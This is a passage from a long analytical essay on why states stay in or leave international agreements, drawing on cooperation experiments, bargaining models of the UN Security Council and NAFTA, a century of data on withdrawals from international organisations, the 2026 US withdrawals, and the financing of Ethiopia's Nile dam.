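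Whether this carries over depends on how contributions turn into benefits. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, tested 16 versions of the game with more than 1,600 participants in person. When every extra contribution produced a proportional benefit, giving more tokens to the more productive players had the same advantage. When the group received a fixed reward only if its contributions reached a threshold, unequal tokens always lowered the group's earnings. Pairs with unequal tokens often missed the threshold in the early rounds. Wang and colleagues think players disagreed about what was fair, with some perhaps expecting equal amounts and others equal proportions. If AI safety only works above some minimum of joint effort, a very capable member may help less than Olson's example implies.

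### Adding a way out

In those experiments the richer player had more tokens but no way to manage without the group. *Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality* (Gross, Veistola and colleagues, 2020) also varied the option to act alone. The experiment divided 200 people into groups of four, and each group faced a problem like a rising sea every round. If the members together paid 180 units, everyone was safe. In most rounds, members could also buy safety for themselves alone, at a price between 45 and 75 units. Anyone left unprotected lost whatever they had kept. In half the groups each member had 90 units, and in the other half two members had 120 and two had 60.

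With no private option, groups solved the problem together 78 per cent of the time, and unequal wealth made no significant difference. With the private option at 45, the equal groups never did so, and the unequal groups managed it 26 per cent of the time. This separates wealth from exit about as cleanly as one could ask: exit did the damage. (The missing effect of wealth is at odds with the threshold games that Wang and colleagues ran, so it may not hold generally.)

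Equal groups lost nothing when all four members went alone at a price of 45, because each member paid exactly its share of the joint solution and took no risk that the others would let it down. In unequal groups, the members with 60 units could not reach the 180 needed for the joint solution by themselves, and they most often lost everything. No single member could pay 180 either, so none of these could be a privileged group. Some of the richer members helped anyway, and those who had shown more concern for strangers in a separate test helped more. Gross and colleagues also let members vote on whether an outsider should decide for the group. Among members with 60 units, 51 per cent voted for this, compared with 37 per cent of those with 120.

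Other experiments found that being able to leave a group can support cooperation. In *Do Cooperators Exit More Readily than Defectors?*, Orbell, Schwartz-Shea and Simmons (1984) found that cooperators left no more often than defectors, and perhaps less often, apparently because the scruple that made them cooperate also made them stay. The researchers had expected cooperators to leave more often, since defectors exploit them.

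*Entry or Exit?* (Nosenzo and Tufano, 2015) tested a one-off game in which two players earned 80 points each if both gave everything and 60 each if neither gave anything. A player who gave nothing to a partner who gave everything earned 100 and left the partner with 40. In one version, either player could cancel the game after seeing the other's contribution, in which case both received 61. Contributions rose, because a free-rider now risked getting 61 instead of 100. Letting players decline the game beforehand did not raise contributions. The option to cancel afterward worked because one player's departure ended the benefit for both, as it does in a two-party treaty but not in a treaty among twenty.

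Players in that game saw exactly what their partner had given. In *Better stuck together or free to go?* (Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener, 2017), pairs learned only whether their joint project had succeeded, and it could fail through bad luck. When working alone paid well, pairs broke up more often than was good for them, partly because people overestimated how likely their partner was to leave. A member can therefore quit an arrangement that still benefits it because it fears that others will leave first.

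### From players to governments

The experimenters in these games randomly assigned the tokens or the way out, so a new government or a change in prices can't explain the difference between groups. Real treaties usually lack that comparison.

In most of the games, however, no player had promised anything. Someone who bought private protection broke no rule, so the experiments measure how an outside option affects willingness to contribute, not whether it makes parties abandon commitments. The players were strangers deciding for themselves over small sums; those in the 2019 study earned an average bonus of $1.70. A government answers to voters and ministries, can negotiate before it acts, and deals with the same countries on many other matters. It also seldom knows what its outside option is worth, whereas the players saw the value of theirs on a screen. Hilbe told Nautilus that solving a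 simple model of cooperation doesn't solve climate change, though it may clarify some of the strategic choices.

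## Using the ability to leave as bargaining power

In most of those games, a player with a way out could only use it or ignore it, but a government can also talk about leaving first. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people disappointed by a firm or organisation can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. He observed that complaints carry more weight when the people in charge know that the complainer could leave. Renegotiation uses voice in this way, because one party asks for different terms while the others know it could leave.

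A threat to leave gives a member leverage only if its departure would hurt those who stay. Hirschman had been puzzled that the Nigerian railways lost freight to lorries for years and did not improve. Public money covered the losses, and few people were left to press the managers because the customers with the most to complain about had switched to lorries.

Arden's departure would hurt Corrin. Under their original quota each country earned 3 a year, and each would have earned 1 if the agreement collapsed. Once new boats let Arden earn 3 by itself, no concern for the future was enough to hold it to a quota worth 3. But the two countries still earn 6 a year together under the agreement, compared with 4 after a collapse. If Corrin gives up enough of its catch to make Arden's quota worth 4 and its own worth 2, both do better than they would apart. The threshold at which Arden complies is then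 (5 − 4)/(5 − 3), or 0.5, the same as before Arden got the new boats.

However, better terms for the newly independent member can make another member less reliable. Corrin now has more reason to cheat. If cheating would still earn it 5, its own threshold rises from 0.5 to (5 − 2)/(5 − 1), or 0.75.

If an agreement produces more in total than its collapse would, and members can shift the gains among themselves, some division leaves every member better off than leaving would. So when one member's alternatives to the agreement improve, one would expect the members to renegotiate the terms and keep the agreement. Much of bargaining theory tries to explain why they sometimes fail to do so.

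### A superpower and a veto

Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (Voeten, 2001) models what happens when a superpower can also act outside the Council, alone or with an ally. A simplified version with two players and invented numbers shows how the threat to act outside the Council works.

In a simple example, possible policies towards a hostile government lie on a scale from 0, a full military campaign, to 1, the lifting of all sanctions. The superpower wants 0 and its opponent, which has a veto, wants 1. The status quo is 0.6. Each side's loss is the distance between the outcome and what it wanted. The superpower can also act alone and get 0, but it then loses 0.4 through spending, casualties and foreign anger.

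The superpower would lose 0.4 by acting alone and 0.6 under the status quo, so its threat to act alone is credible, and the opponent can no longer protect the status quo with a veto. But both sides prefer any deal between 0 and 0.4 to unilateral action. With a deal at 0.3, for example, the superpower would lose 0.3 instead of 0.4, and the opponent would lose 0.7 instead of 1. Where they settle in that range depends on who makes the offers, and Voeten finds that the agreement usually falls short of what the superpower wanted most.

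If the cost of acting alone is 0.7, the superpower prefers the status quo to acting alone, so its threat fails and the opponent's veto holds. If the cost drops to 0.1, the range shrinks to between 0 and 0.1. The superpower then gets nearly everything it wants and still has a small reason to go through the Council, which disappears only if the cost is zero.

All of this assumes that the opponent knows the superpower's cost. If the opponent instead thinks it could be either 0.4 or 0.7, the superpower can't resolve the uncertainty by announcing its cost, because it would claim 0.4 either way. The opponent can offer a deal at 0.4, which the superpower would accept whatever its cost, or use its veto.

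| Opponent's choice | If acting alone costs the superpower 0.4 | If it costs 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Offer 0.4 | Superpower accepts; opponent loses 0.6 | Superpower accepts; opponent loses 0.6 |
| Veto | Superpower acts alone; opponent loses 1 | Status quo stays; opponent loses 0.4 |

If the opponent thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the cost is 0.4, its expected loss from a veto is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.4, or 0.55. That is less than 0.6, so it vetoes. If the cost is in fact 0.4, the superpower acts alone, and both sides end up worse off than with a deal at 0.3, even though neither made a foolish decision given what it knew.

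If the opponent thinks the chance is one in two, its expected loss from a veto is 0.7, so it makes the offer. A superpower with a cost of 0.7 then gets authorisation for something it would never have done alone. Voeten finds both results in his fuller model, which he uses to help explain why the Council failed to agree on Kosovo. In March 1999, after Russia had made clear that it would block a resolution authorising force, NATO began bombing Yugoslavia without one.

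On this reading, Russia would have done better to accept a limited resolution, but refused because it doubted NATO's resolve. This is plausible but hard to confirm. Russian leaders may have preferred openly opposing a larger war to approving a smaller one, in which case no deal was available. Von Einsiedel, Malone and Stagno Ugarte write in the introduction to their book on the Security Council that the dispute left "lasting scars in Moscow", which fits either explanation. NATO's members had bypassed the Council, and many lawyers thought they had breached the UN Charter. But none of them left the UN, and within three months the Council had authorised a peacekeeping force for Kosovo.

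Good Authority's *All this has happened before … and it will happen again* (2013) applies Voeten's argument to the dispute over Syria's chemical weapons, in which an American threat to intervene led to a disarmament plan that the United States and Russia agreed to take to the Council. Such threats usually end in action that the Council has authorised, as in Bosnia and Haiti; Kosovo and Iraq are the exceptions. According to the same article, the Council passed 22 resolutions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it authorise force, from 1945 to 1989, and 145 from 1990 to 1998.

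During the Cold War, either superpower risked a dangerous escalation by acting alone. The Soviet collapse removed most of that risk for the United States, which made acting alone a much better option. Over the next decade, the United States worked through the UN Security Council far more than before, the opposite of what we would expect if states abandoned shared rules once they could act alone. Russia's aims had also changed, so the improvement in the United States' alternative doesn't fully explain the increase.

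### Go-it-alone power

Voeten's opponent can defend the status quo with a veto unless the superpower's threat is credible. Other countries have no such protection. Suppose Mexico would get a payoff of 5 if North America had no free-trade agreement, 3 if it joined one, and 2 if its neighbours had one without it. Once its neighbours go ahead, Mexico can no longer get 5, so it joins to get 3 rather than 2, even though nobody has threatened it. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber calls the ability to put others in this position "go-it-alone power".

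In *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon*, Gruber (1999) argues that the governments of Mexico and Canada intensely disliked NAFTA, their trade agreement with the United States. They joined without being bullied, he argues, because they did not want to be left behind. In *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, he makes a similar argument about European monetary cooperation, whose architects could remove the status quo from everyone else's options.

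Cameron's account of the negotiations supports the NAFTA story for Canada, but less clearly for Mexico. In *North American Free Trade, Public Goods, and Asymmetrical Bargaining*, he writes that Canadian politicians were reluctant because they expected neither substantial economic benefits nor more influence. Mexico, however, was seeking economic benefits, which sounds less like a government trying to limit its losses. The two accounts may not conflict, since joining can leave a country better off than staying out but worse off than if there were no agreement. Deciding between them would require knowing what Mexican officials thought they would get if nobody signed. *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Rosecrance's review of Gruber's book on the subject, credits Gruber with new insight into why states join institutions but rejects his explanation for the institutions' growing number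 and strength.

If Gruber is right, a country may belong to an agreement even though it was better off before the agreement existed. Such a reluctant member isn't necessarily more likely than others to leave when it acquires resources of its own. Leaving would give Mexico 2, not the 5 it once had, so new resources would have to raise that 2 above the 3 it gets as a member before leaving became attractive.

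In 2017 the Trump administration threatened to withdraw from NAFTA, and the three member governments negotiated a replacement that, among other changes, required more of each car to come from North America. Trump had campaigned against the agreement. His predecessors had the same option to leave, and the United States had acquired no important new resource before he made the threat.

### Institutions with competitors

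An institution may be quicker to offer better terms to a member that has grown stronger if that member can easily go elsewhere. Lipscy (2015), in *Explaining Institutional Change*, compares international institutions to firms. He argues that influence shifts slowly among members in fields with few competing institutions, because dissatisfied members have poor alternatives, but that an institution facing severe competition soon reflects changes in its members' interests and power.

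He tested this on the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which governments designed together at Bretton Woods in 1944. The two have nearly the same members and similar voting systems, in which richer countries have more votes, but they do different work. Many governments, regional banks and charities can finance a dam or a school, so a country unhappy with the World Bank can lend or borrow elsewhere. In a financial crisis, a government needs a large loan within days from a lender that can impose unpopular conditions, and few lenders other than the Fund can provide one. Japan's economy overtook those of the large European countries well before Japan had more votes than they did. It became the World Bank's second-largest shareholder in the mid-1980s but did not reach second place at the Fund until the early 1990s.

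Comparing two institutions can't rule out every other difference between them as an explanation, but it suggests an answer to Hirschman's railway problem. The railway's managers could tolerate losing customers, but a development bank loses influence and money if a large shareholder puts its funds elsewhere, so the other shareholders have a reason to accommodate that shareholder.

### A promise that a rising party cannot make

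Bargaining can fail even when both sides know each other's strength exactly. James Fearon explained why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell developed the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). A party that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its future strength to demand more, because it will then have every reason to do so.

Suppose Arden and Corrin will divide a catch worth 10 a year for five years, and Arden's boats arrive at the end of the first year. Either country can force a showdown, which settles the division permanently but wastes 1 a year. Before the boats arrive, a showdown would leave Corrin with 6 a year and Arden with 3. Afterward, it would leave Corrin with 2 and Arden with 7.

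If Corrin waits, Arden will insist on at least 7 a year from the second year, leaving Corrin at most 3. Even if Arden hands over the entire first-year catch as compensation, Corrin gets at most 10 + 4 × 3, or 22, over the five years. A showdown now would give it 5 × 6, or 30, so Corrin forces one. Both would prefer a steady division of 6.5 to Corrin and 3.5 to Arden, which would give them 32.5 and 17.5 in total instead of the 30 and 15 they get from the showdown, but Arden would abandon that division as soon as its boats arrived.

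The shift in strength has to be large and fast for this to happen. If Arden's boats arrived one at a time over twenty years, Corrin would lose little by waiting another year, and the two could adjust their terms as they went. The example also assumes that a showdown settles things for good, which may be true of a war but is seldom true of a treaty. A declining state that pushes through a favourable treaty today must still worry that the rising state will break it later, so it has reason to ask for terms that are hard to reverse. The draft treaty on superintelligence includes such a term, requiring a departing state to remove or disable its chip clusters.

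A rising party has reason to delay. If Arden signs today, it gets 3 a year for as long as the agreement lasts. If it waits two years for its boats, it gets 1 a year in the meantime and then has the strength to obtain 4. By waiting, it loses 2 in each of the first two years and gains 1 in every later year, so it comes out ahead if it is planning for more than six years. Fearon argued more generally in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that caring about the future makes states more likely to keep an agreement, but also gives them more reason to hold out for good terms, since they expect to live with them for a long time.

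These arguments predict that a rising party will put off a binding agreement, or sign only one that is short or easy to reopen, while a declining party will press for an agreement now that is long and hard to leave. Statistical studies of withdrawals can test whether shifts in power lead to exit, but they won't capture much of this behaviour, because nobody records the treaties that a rising state put off signing.

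A rising state has less reason to delay joining an institution that adjusts as readily as Lipscy's competitive ones, since it can join now and ask for more later. But the declining members know this too, so they have less reason to make concessions in exchange for terms that won't last. A treaty that is easy to revise may keep its rising members but disappoint everyone who joined to hold those members to their commitments.

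### Approval that powerful states could do without

In Voeten's model, acting alone has a disadvantage for the superpower. Thompson (2006), in *Coercion Through IOs*, tries to explain where much of that disadvantage comes from, and why strong states ask international organisations for permission to use force when they don't need the organisations' troops or money.

Thompson thinks powerful states go through international organisations to inform two audiences. One is foreign leaders, who want to know how far the state means to go. It can say that its aims are limited, but a state with larger ambitions would say the same. Going through an organisation it doesn't control is more convincing because this has drawbacks that a state planning to conquer the region would be unwilling to accept. Thompson lists four: the state has fewer options, must bargain with other members, has to wait, and comes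 under closer scrutiny afterward.

The other audience is the foreign public, who know little about the dispute and have little reason to study it. They can use the organisation's approval as a shortcut. Approval from a coalition of close allies gives them almost no information, since allies would probably agree anyway. The Security Council's members have very different interests, so its approval is better evidence that an intervention serves more than one country.

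Thompson's main case is the war over Kuwait, which Iraq invaded on 2 August 1990. The Council imposed an embargo four days later, but for weeks the American and British navies let ships through. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, wanted to stop them at once. James Baker, the American secretary of state, insisted on waiting because he feared losing Soviet support. The Council did not authorise the navies to use force until 25 August, or authorise war until 29 November. The Soviet Union wanted to give Iraq until 31 January to withdraw, but the United States wanted an earlier date, and they settled on a French compromise of 15 January.

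The delay gave Iraq time to prepare and allowed American opposition to the war to grow. In return, almost forty countries contributed personnel, and the United States received about $54 billion, mostly from Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates, Japan and Germany. By November every European and Arab member of the emerging coalition except Britain had made the Council's approval a condition of supporting an attack. President Bush later wrote that occupying Iraq would have gone far beyond what the resolutions allowed. He had other reasons to stop, including the cost of an occupation, so the resolutions may have restrained him less than his memoir suggests.

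The Council's approval won support for the war more easily than help with it. In France, 75 per cent of people approved of using force in October 1990, but on the eve of war 57 per cent opposed French military involvement. Thompson takes this as a sign that the Council had given people information about the war rather than a sense of duty to take part in it. He also notes that in 325 pages of speeches at four Council debates, only one speaker used the word "legitimate" or "legitimacy" to praise the Council or its resolutions. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because speakers often called the resolutions the will of the international community, which is close to a claim of legitimacy.

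He compares the war over Kuwait with the Iraq war of 2003, which the United States began without the Council's authorisation. About 70 per cent of Western Europeans had supported the first war, while a European poll in January 2003 found 19 per cent in favour of the second. Authorisation was not the only difference between the wars, since Iraq had invaded a neighbour in 1990 but not in 2003. Another poll that month offers a more useful comparison, because the prospect of UN authorisation raised support for the same war by 30 to 50 per cent in most EU countries.

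The 2003 war also shows that a powerful state commits itself to little by seeking approval. Thompson uses the war as his example of why international organisations typically can't stop such a state from backing out. The United States still lost help it wanted by acting without approval. In March 2003 the Turkish parliament refused to let American ground troops attack Iraq from Turkey. A Turkish diplomat told Thompson that a UN resolution would have changed public opinion enough for the government to agree.

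## What a century of withdrawals shows

If rising parties gain by waiting and declining ones by pressing their case early, the countries that leave international organisations should more often be in decline. Researchers can check this because formal exits are dated and usually reported in newspapers. For *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), the political scientists von Borzyskowski and Vabulas searched news archives for every case since 1914 in which a country left an international organisation or was suspended by its other members. Their 2026 policy brief, *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, reports 488 exits. Of these, 387 were withdrawals up to 2022, or three to four a year across 198 countries and 534 organisations.

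The yearly number of withdrawals hasn't grown, even though there are many more organisations to leave than in 1914. It jumped between 1935 and 1940, when the Axis powers and several other countries left the League of Nations and the International Labour Organization, and again between 1949 and 1952, when the Soviet Union and other Eastern European countries left bodies such as the World Health Organization.

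By some calculations, governments drop about 90 per cent of their threats to withdraw. In 2018, for example, the Trump administration announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail. It renegotiated lower costs for the United States and cancelled the withdrawal before the waiting period ended. The 90 per cent figure doesn't show how often threats succeed, though, because a government may also drop a threat that nobody believed.

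About half of the countries that leave an international organisation later return to it, according to the brief. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), an earlier article by the same authors, puts the share at 40 per cent. Seychelles left the Southern African Development Community in 2003 because it was short of foreign currency and saw little justification for contributing $550,000 a year. It rejoined once its finances had improved. Canada left three organisations after an austerity budget in the early 2010s. Both countries left to save money, not because they had acquired enough to manage alone.

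### Who leaves

In their first statistical study, from 2019, the pair covered 493 organisations since 1945 and about 200 withdrawals. They examined each country's membership of each organisation year by year, looking for what distinguished the few years in which a country withdrew from the many in which it stayed. Because withdrawals are rare, they used a form of regression designed for rare events.

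Countries were more likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of the other members, and when other members had already left. How democratic the country and the organisation's members were also mattered, but less. The 2019 study tested changes in national power too, using the Composite Index of National Capability, which averages a country's shares of the world's population, urban population, military personnel, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel production. Changes in the index were not among the main factors the study identified.

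Power matters more in von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's later work. In the book and the 2026 brief, they report that countries losing power relative to others are more likely to withdraw, while rising countries have reason to wait. They attribute this to bargaining, because a declining country expects its threats to carry less weight later.

On average, rising countries don't withdraw more often, which counts against the simple claim that countries abandon shared rules as they become able to act alone. This is the broadest evidence on the question because it covers a century of cases rather than a few famous ones. But the brief doesn't give the size of the effect, so it doesn't show whether decline makes withdrawal slightly or much more likely.

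The finding also concerns how a country's power changes, rather than how much it has. A country can lose power relative to others for decades and still be better able to act alone than almost any other, as Britain was when it voted to leave the European Union. So the evidence counts against the idea that newly strong countries leave, but it doesn't rule out that strong ones do. Organisations whose members differ more in power seem to lose members more often, but this doesn't show whether the strong or the weak members leave.

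A rising country that stays may also have obtained better terms, or may be breaking the rules while still a member, and a count of withdrawals would not capture either possibility.

Comparing organisations gives a rough test of whether countries leave more readily when they have alternatives. Organisations with more competitors, meaning others that do similar work in the same region, don't lose members more often, and their members criticise them less in public. Organisations with a formal procedure for amending their treaty lose fewer members, which fits the idea that a dissatisfied country will stay if it can change the terms. These are correlations, and counting organisations in the same field is a crude measure of what a particular member could obtain elsewhere.

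Even the strongest predictor, diverging preferences, predicts poorly in individual cases. *Exit from intergovernmental organizations*, a study of how domestic politics affects withdrawal, points out that in many cases a country's preferences differ enough to predict an exit that never happens. Something else must determine which dissatisfied members leave.

Researchers disagree about whether nationalism drives withdrawals. In the 2019 study, nationalist governments were no more likely than others to withdraw between 1975 and 2014, but Choi found that nationalism is an important driver. The dispute is partly about measurement, as is clear from the title of the pair's response, *On IGO withdrawal by states vs leaders, and exogenous measures for inference* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2021). An exogenous measure doesn't depend on the outcome it is supposed to explain. If researchers call a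 leader nationalist partly because he attacks international organisations, they will naturally find that nationalists leave them. But if they look only at party labels, they may miss a nationalist whose party isn't labelled nationalist.

The pair stood by their original finding in 2026, adding that nationalist governments are much more common than withdrawals. That only shows that nationalism isn't enough by itself to cause a withdrawal. Nationalism could still make one more likely, and the pair accept that it has contributed to some exits.

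### What leaving costs

Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* examines how countries treat one that withdraws from a treaty. From 1945 to 2010, countries ratified multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations 74,255 times and withdrew unilaterally only 572 times, or about once for every 130 ratifications.

One departure can encourage others, so Schmidt looked only at the first country to leave each treaty, which gave him 222 cases. He then compared the treaty's other members with non-members, before and after the exit. Over the next seven years, the other members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with the country that had left. Non-members did not react in the same way.

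That difference suggests that leaving an agreement damages a country's relations with the partners it let down more than its general reputation. The effect was larger when the exit attracted more attention. After a country left a security or economic treaty, its former partners also became less willing to join it in agreements on other subjects. In 1966, France withdrew from the agreement governing NATO forces stationed on members' territory. Its allies had known this was coming, but they were still angry and tried to punish France.

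*The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025), a chapter of the pair's book, finds other harms to countries that leave organisations. They tend to receive worse political-risk ratings, lose investors' confidence and have less chance of winning a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. But their material losses are limited on average. The authors attribute this partly to selection, because governments tend to leave when they would lose little or can find a substitute.

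The countries in the data are those that judged the likely losses from leaving acceptable, so their modest losses don't show what would happen to a more dependent member that left. They do suggest that some governments consider their alternatives before leaving, as the claim about independence assumes. The averages don't show whether those alternatives had recently improved.

### Whether the organisation survives

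Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, and 136 of them died. They counted an organisation as dead if it fell below three member countries, held no full meeting for ten years or closed its secretariat, but not if it merged or was replaced. Withdrawals in general did not make death significantly more likely, nor did several members leaving at once.

A founding member's withdrawal was associated with a higher risk of an organisation dying. The estimated coefficient of 1.664 means that an organisation was about five times as likely to die in the year after a founder announced its withdrawal. The estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error that implies a range from about 1.4 to 20 times. A founder's exit may also be a symptom of decline rather than its cause. Founders left the Warsaw Pact, for example, but the end of the Cold War explains both their departure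 and the alliance's collapse.

The result was the opposite when economically powerful members left. Members counted as powerful if they were among the organisation's top three economies or in its top 20 per cent. Of the 51 organisations that lost such a member, 44 survived and five died. The statistical model implies that a powerful member's exit reduces the risk of death almost to zero, which can't be realistic when five of the organisations died. The estimate probably reflects a lack of deaths in the year immediately after such exits. The simple count is more useful, though powerful countries may belong to sturdier organisations in the first place.

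When the United States left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 1996, the organisation lost a quarter of its budget. It cut staff and restructured. These reforms persuaded Britain and Germany to stay, and Denmark promised additional money. But Britain left in 2012, and eight more countries, including Denmark, left over the next five years. They may have been following Britain's example or may have shared its complaints. The organisation survived, which fits Keohane's argument about regimes outlasting their strongest member, but with fewer of the countries that had once funded it.

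The members of the International Bauxite Association produced the ore used to make aluminium, and Australia accounted for 30 per cent of world output. Australia often wanted different policies from the other members because its economy was more diversified. It announced its departure in 1991, and the association dissolved a few years later. Australia's bauxite production is closer to the resource in the claim than total national wealth is, since Australia could sell bauxite without the association's help. But Australia had also been a producer while it was a member, so this ability was not new.

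In *After Exit*, Heinkelmann-Wild (2021) examined what happened to multilateral institutions after the United States left them. An institution was more likely to survive if other countries took over the leadership or it had enough authority and capacity of its own. A dominant member's exit is therefore easier to survive if the remaining members have money and expertise to spare. Independent resources can thus help those members keep a regime going, as well as help one member leave it.

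### What counts as leaving

The datasets on organisations cover bodies with a founding treaty, at least three member countries, a secretariat and regular meetings. They don't record when states break an organisation's rules, bypass it or never join. The United States has delayed or withheld payments to the UN and blocked the appointment of judges to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, but neither action counts as an exit. A government that ignored an AI summit declaration wouldn't appear in the data either.

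The choice of definition changes the numbers considerably:

| Count | What it includes | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Borzyskowski and Vabulas | Any country leaving a formal organisation | 1914–2022 | 387 |
| Schmidt | One country leaving a multilateral treaty while others stay | 1945–2010 | 572 |
| von Borzyskowski and Vabulas | Formal organisations that the United States left | 1919–2011 | 12 |
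| Heinkelmann-Wild | US withdrawals from multilateral institutions more broadly | 1945–2020 | 115 |

The United States has seldom left formal organisations, but a broader count of its withdrawals over a similar period is nearly ten times as large.

National power is also a poor measure of control over the resource that members share. If Arden used its oil money to buy fishing boats, its steel production and army would stay the same, and its score on the capability index might hardly move. And a country's population and army could grow without making it less dependent on imported chips. The finding that rising countries tend to wait is therefore good evidence about general power, but much weaker evidence about a country that has just replaced something its partners used to supply.

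### The American list of January 2026

On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 of them linked to the UN. MercoPress's *Trump orders US out of 66 "wasteful" international organizations* (2026) lists the UN climate convention, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and UN Women among them. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that progressive ideologies had captured many of these bodies.

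Most of the US exits on the list would not count as withdrawals in the historical data. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas say that only a handful of these are on the list, including the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Most of the other non-UN entries are forums, coalitions, funds and programmes. A few entries have no member countries, such as the UN University, which published the pair's brief. The exact count depends on how one classifies each body. The International Renewable Energy Agency, for example, is also on the list and has a founding treaty, a secretariat and regular meetings.

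The announcement is still the longest of its kind, and some of the formal commitments among its entries matter a great deal. According to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean for climate*, no other country has ever announced that it wants to leave the climate convention. Withdrawal takes effect one year after written notice, so the United States was still a party in early October 2026. Other entries may also have waiting periods, during which an administration can reverse its decision.

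The American Society of International Law (ASIL) noted after the announcement that the government has continued to review its memberships. In late September 2026, the government gave notice that it was leaving the Group of States against Corruption, a European monitoring body it had taken part in since 2000. Lee (2026) reported in *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* that only Russia and Belarus had left before.

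The United States did not announce plans to leave the UN, where it has a veto in the Security Council, or the World Bank, where it has the most votes. It also kept its place in the International Telecommunication Union, where it competes with China over standards. So it tended to leave bodies where it had less influence and whose aims the administration disliked. The ability to act alone was probably not the main reason for leaving, because the government stayed in organisations where its resources give it the most power.

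The United States has been the world's largest economy for more than a century, so it had not recently gained the means to do without the organisations it left. Over that time it has joined, left and rejoined many of them. It announced its departure from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organisation, in 1983, returned in 2003, left again in 2018 and returned in 2023. In 2025 it announced a third departure, due to take effect at the end of 2026. American wealth may have made each exit possible, but the reversals followed changes in American governments and foreign policy, and in some cases reforms at UNESCO.

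## Independent money: the Nile dam, development loans and vaccines

Money is easier to trace than national power in general, because loans and contracts have dates. A government that needs someone else's money usually has to accept conditions, some of which protect other countries. If it finds the money elsewhere, it avoids the conditions without leaving any organisation.

### The dam on the Blue Nile

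The Blue Nile rises in Ethiopia and meets the White Nile in Sudan. The combined river flows on to Egypt and supplies almost all of the country's fresh water. Ethiopia began building the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam on the Blue Nile, near the Sudanese border, in 2011 and inaugurated it on 9 September 2025. A hydroelectric dam returns most of its water to the river, so Egypt and Sudan worry mainly about how fast Ethiopia fills the reservoir and how much water it releases during a drought.

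If Ethiopia had wanted World Bank money, it would have had to face those worries before it started. The Bank's policy, *OP 7.50 Projects on International Waterways*, and the matching procedure, *BP 7.50 Projects on International Waterways*, work roughly like this:

1. The borrower tells the other countries on the river about the project, or lets the Bank tell them. If it refuses both, the Bank stops work on the loan.
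2. The other countries normally have up to six months to reply.
3. If they object, the Bank may ask independent experts to examine the project.
4. The Bank decides. It may go ahead despite the objections, in which case it informs the countries that made them.

An objection therefore delays a loan without vetoing it. It also brings in outside experts and leaves the decision to a board on which the United States, a close partner of Egypt, has the largest share of votes. A government planning a dam that Egypt was sure to oppose couldn't count on getting the loan.

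In the 1950s, Egypt was the country seeking money for a Nile dam. The World Bank offered to help pay for the Aswan High Dam and wanted Egypt to settle its differences with Sudan over the water. The offer lapsed after the United States and Britain withdrew theirs in 1956, and Egypt borrowed from the Soviet Union instead. Egypt still needed Sudan's consent because the reservoir would flood Sudanese land, and the two countries reached an agreement before construction began. Ethiopia needed no such consent for its dam, because the reservoir lies entirely inside Ethiopia.

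According to DW's *Deaths, dollars, disputes* (2025), Ethiopia received nothing for the dam from the IMF, the World Bank or the African Development Bank. The dam cost nearly $5 billion. The government sold bonds, collected donations and encouraged civil servants to give part of their salaries. These contributions made the dam a national cause but paid for little of it. Ethiopia could fund the dam independently mainly because it controlled a bank. Reports at the inauguration said that this state-owned bank had supplied about 91 per cent of the money and the public the other 9 per cent.

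It is less clear how much Egypt's opposition contributed to the lack of foreign money. DW blames the dam's geopolitical sensitivity, but the World Bank had stopped funding major dams in developing countries in the 1980s and 1990s, according to a 2021 article published by the London School of Economics (LSE). Ethiopia also gave the main contract to an Italian firm, Salini, without the competitive bidding that development banks normally require. The Bank might therefore not have funded the dam even if Egypt had not objected.

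Accounts differ on how much China contributed to the dam, largely because they disagree about whether the turbines and power lines count as part of it. Ethiopians often say that they paid for all of it. DW reports that Ethiopia funded the dam wall itself, while Chinese loans helped to pay for turbines and power lines. The LSE article reports that China lent $1.2 billion for power lines in 2013 and promised another $1.8 billion for renewable energy in 2019, and that Chinese firms did much of the building. So Ethiopia could have built the wall without Chinese money, but it would have had more trouble selling the electricity. President Trump says the United States paid for the dam, but neither DW nor the LSE article mentions any American money.

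Borrowing from a Chinese lender doesn't always free a country from involving its neighbours, either. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up with other governments, also requires that the other countries on a river be notified, and it refuses to finance a project if the borrower objects to that notice. But the bank opened in 2016, too late for this decision, and Ethiopia's Chinese loans came from elsewhere.

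### Which promises had Ethiopia made?

Egypt bases its claim to the Nile on agreements that Ethiopia mostly never signed.

| Agreement | Parties | What it says | Ethiopia's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1902 | Britain, Ethiopia | Ethiopia will build nothing that would "arrest" the Blue Nile without British and Sudanese consent | Signed it, but disputes its validity and meaning |
| 1929 | Britain, Egypt | Egypt may block works on the Nile in territories under British rule | Not a party |
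| 1959 | Egypt, Sudan | 55.5 billion cubic metres a year for Egypt, 18.5 billion for Sudan | Not a party; doesn't recognise it |
| 1993 | Egypt, Ethiopia | Neither will use the Nile in ways that could appreciably harm the other | Party |
| 2010 | Several upstream countries | Members will share the river equitably | Party; Egypt and Sudan stayed out |
| 2015 | Egypt, Ethiopia, Sudan | Principles for this dam | Party |

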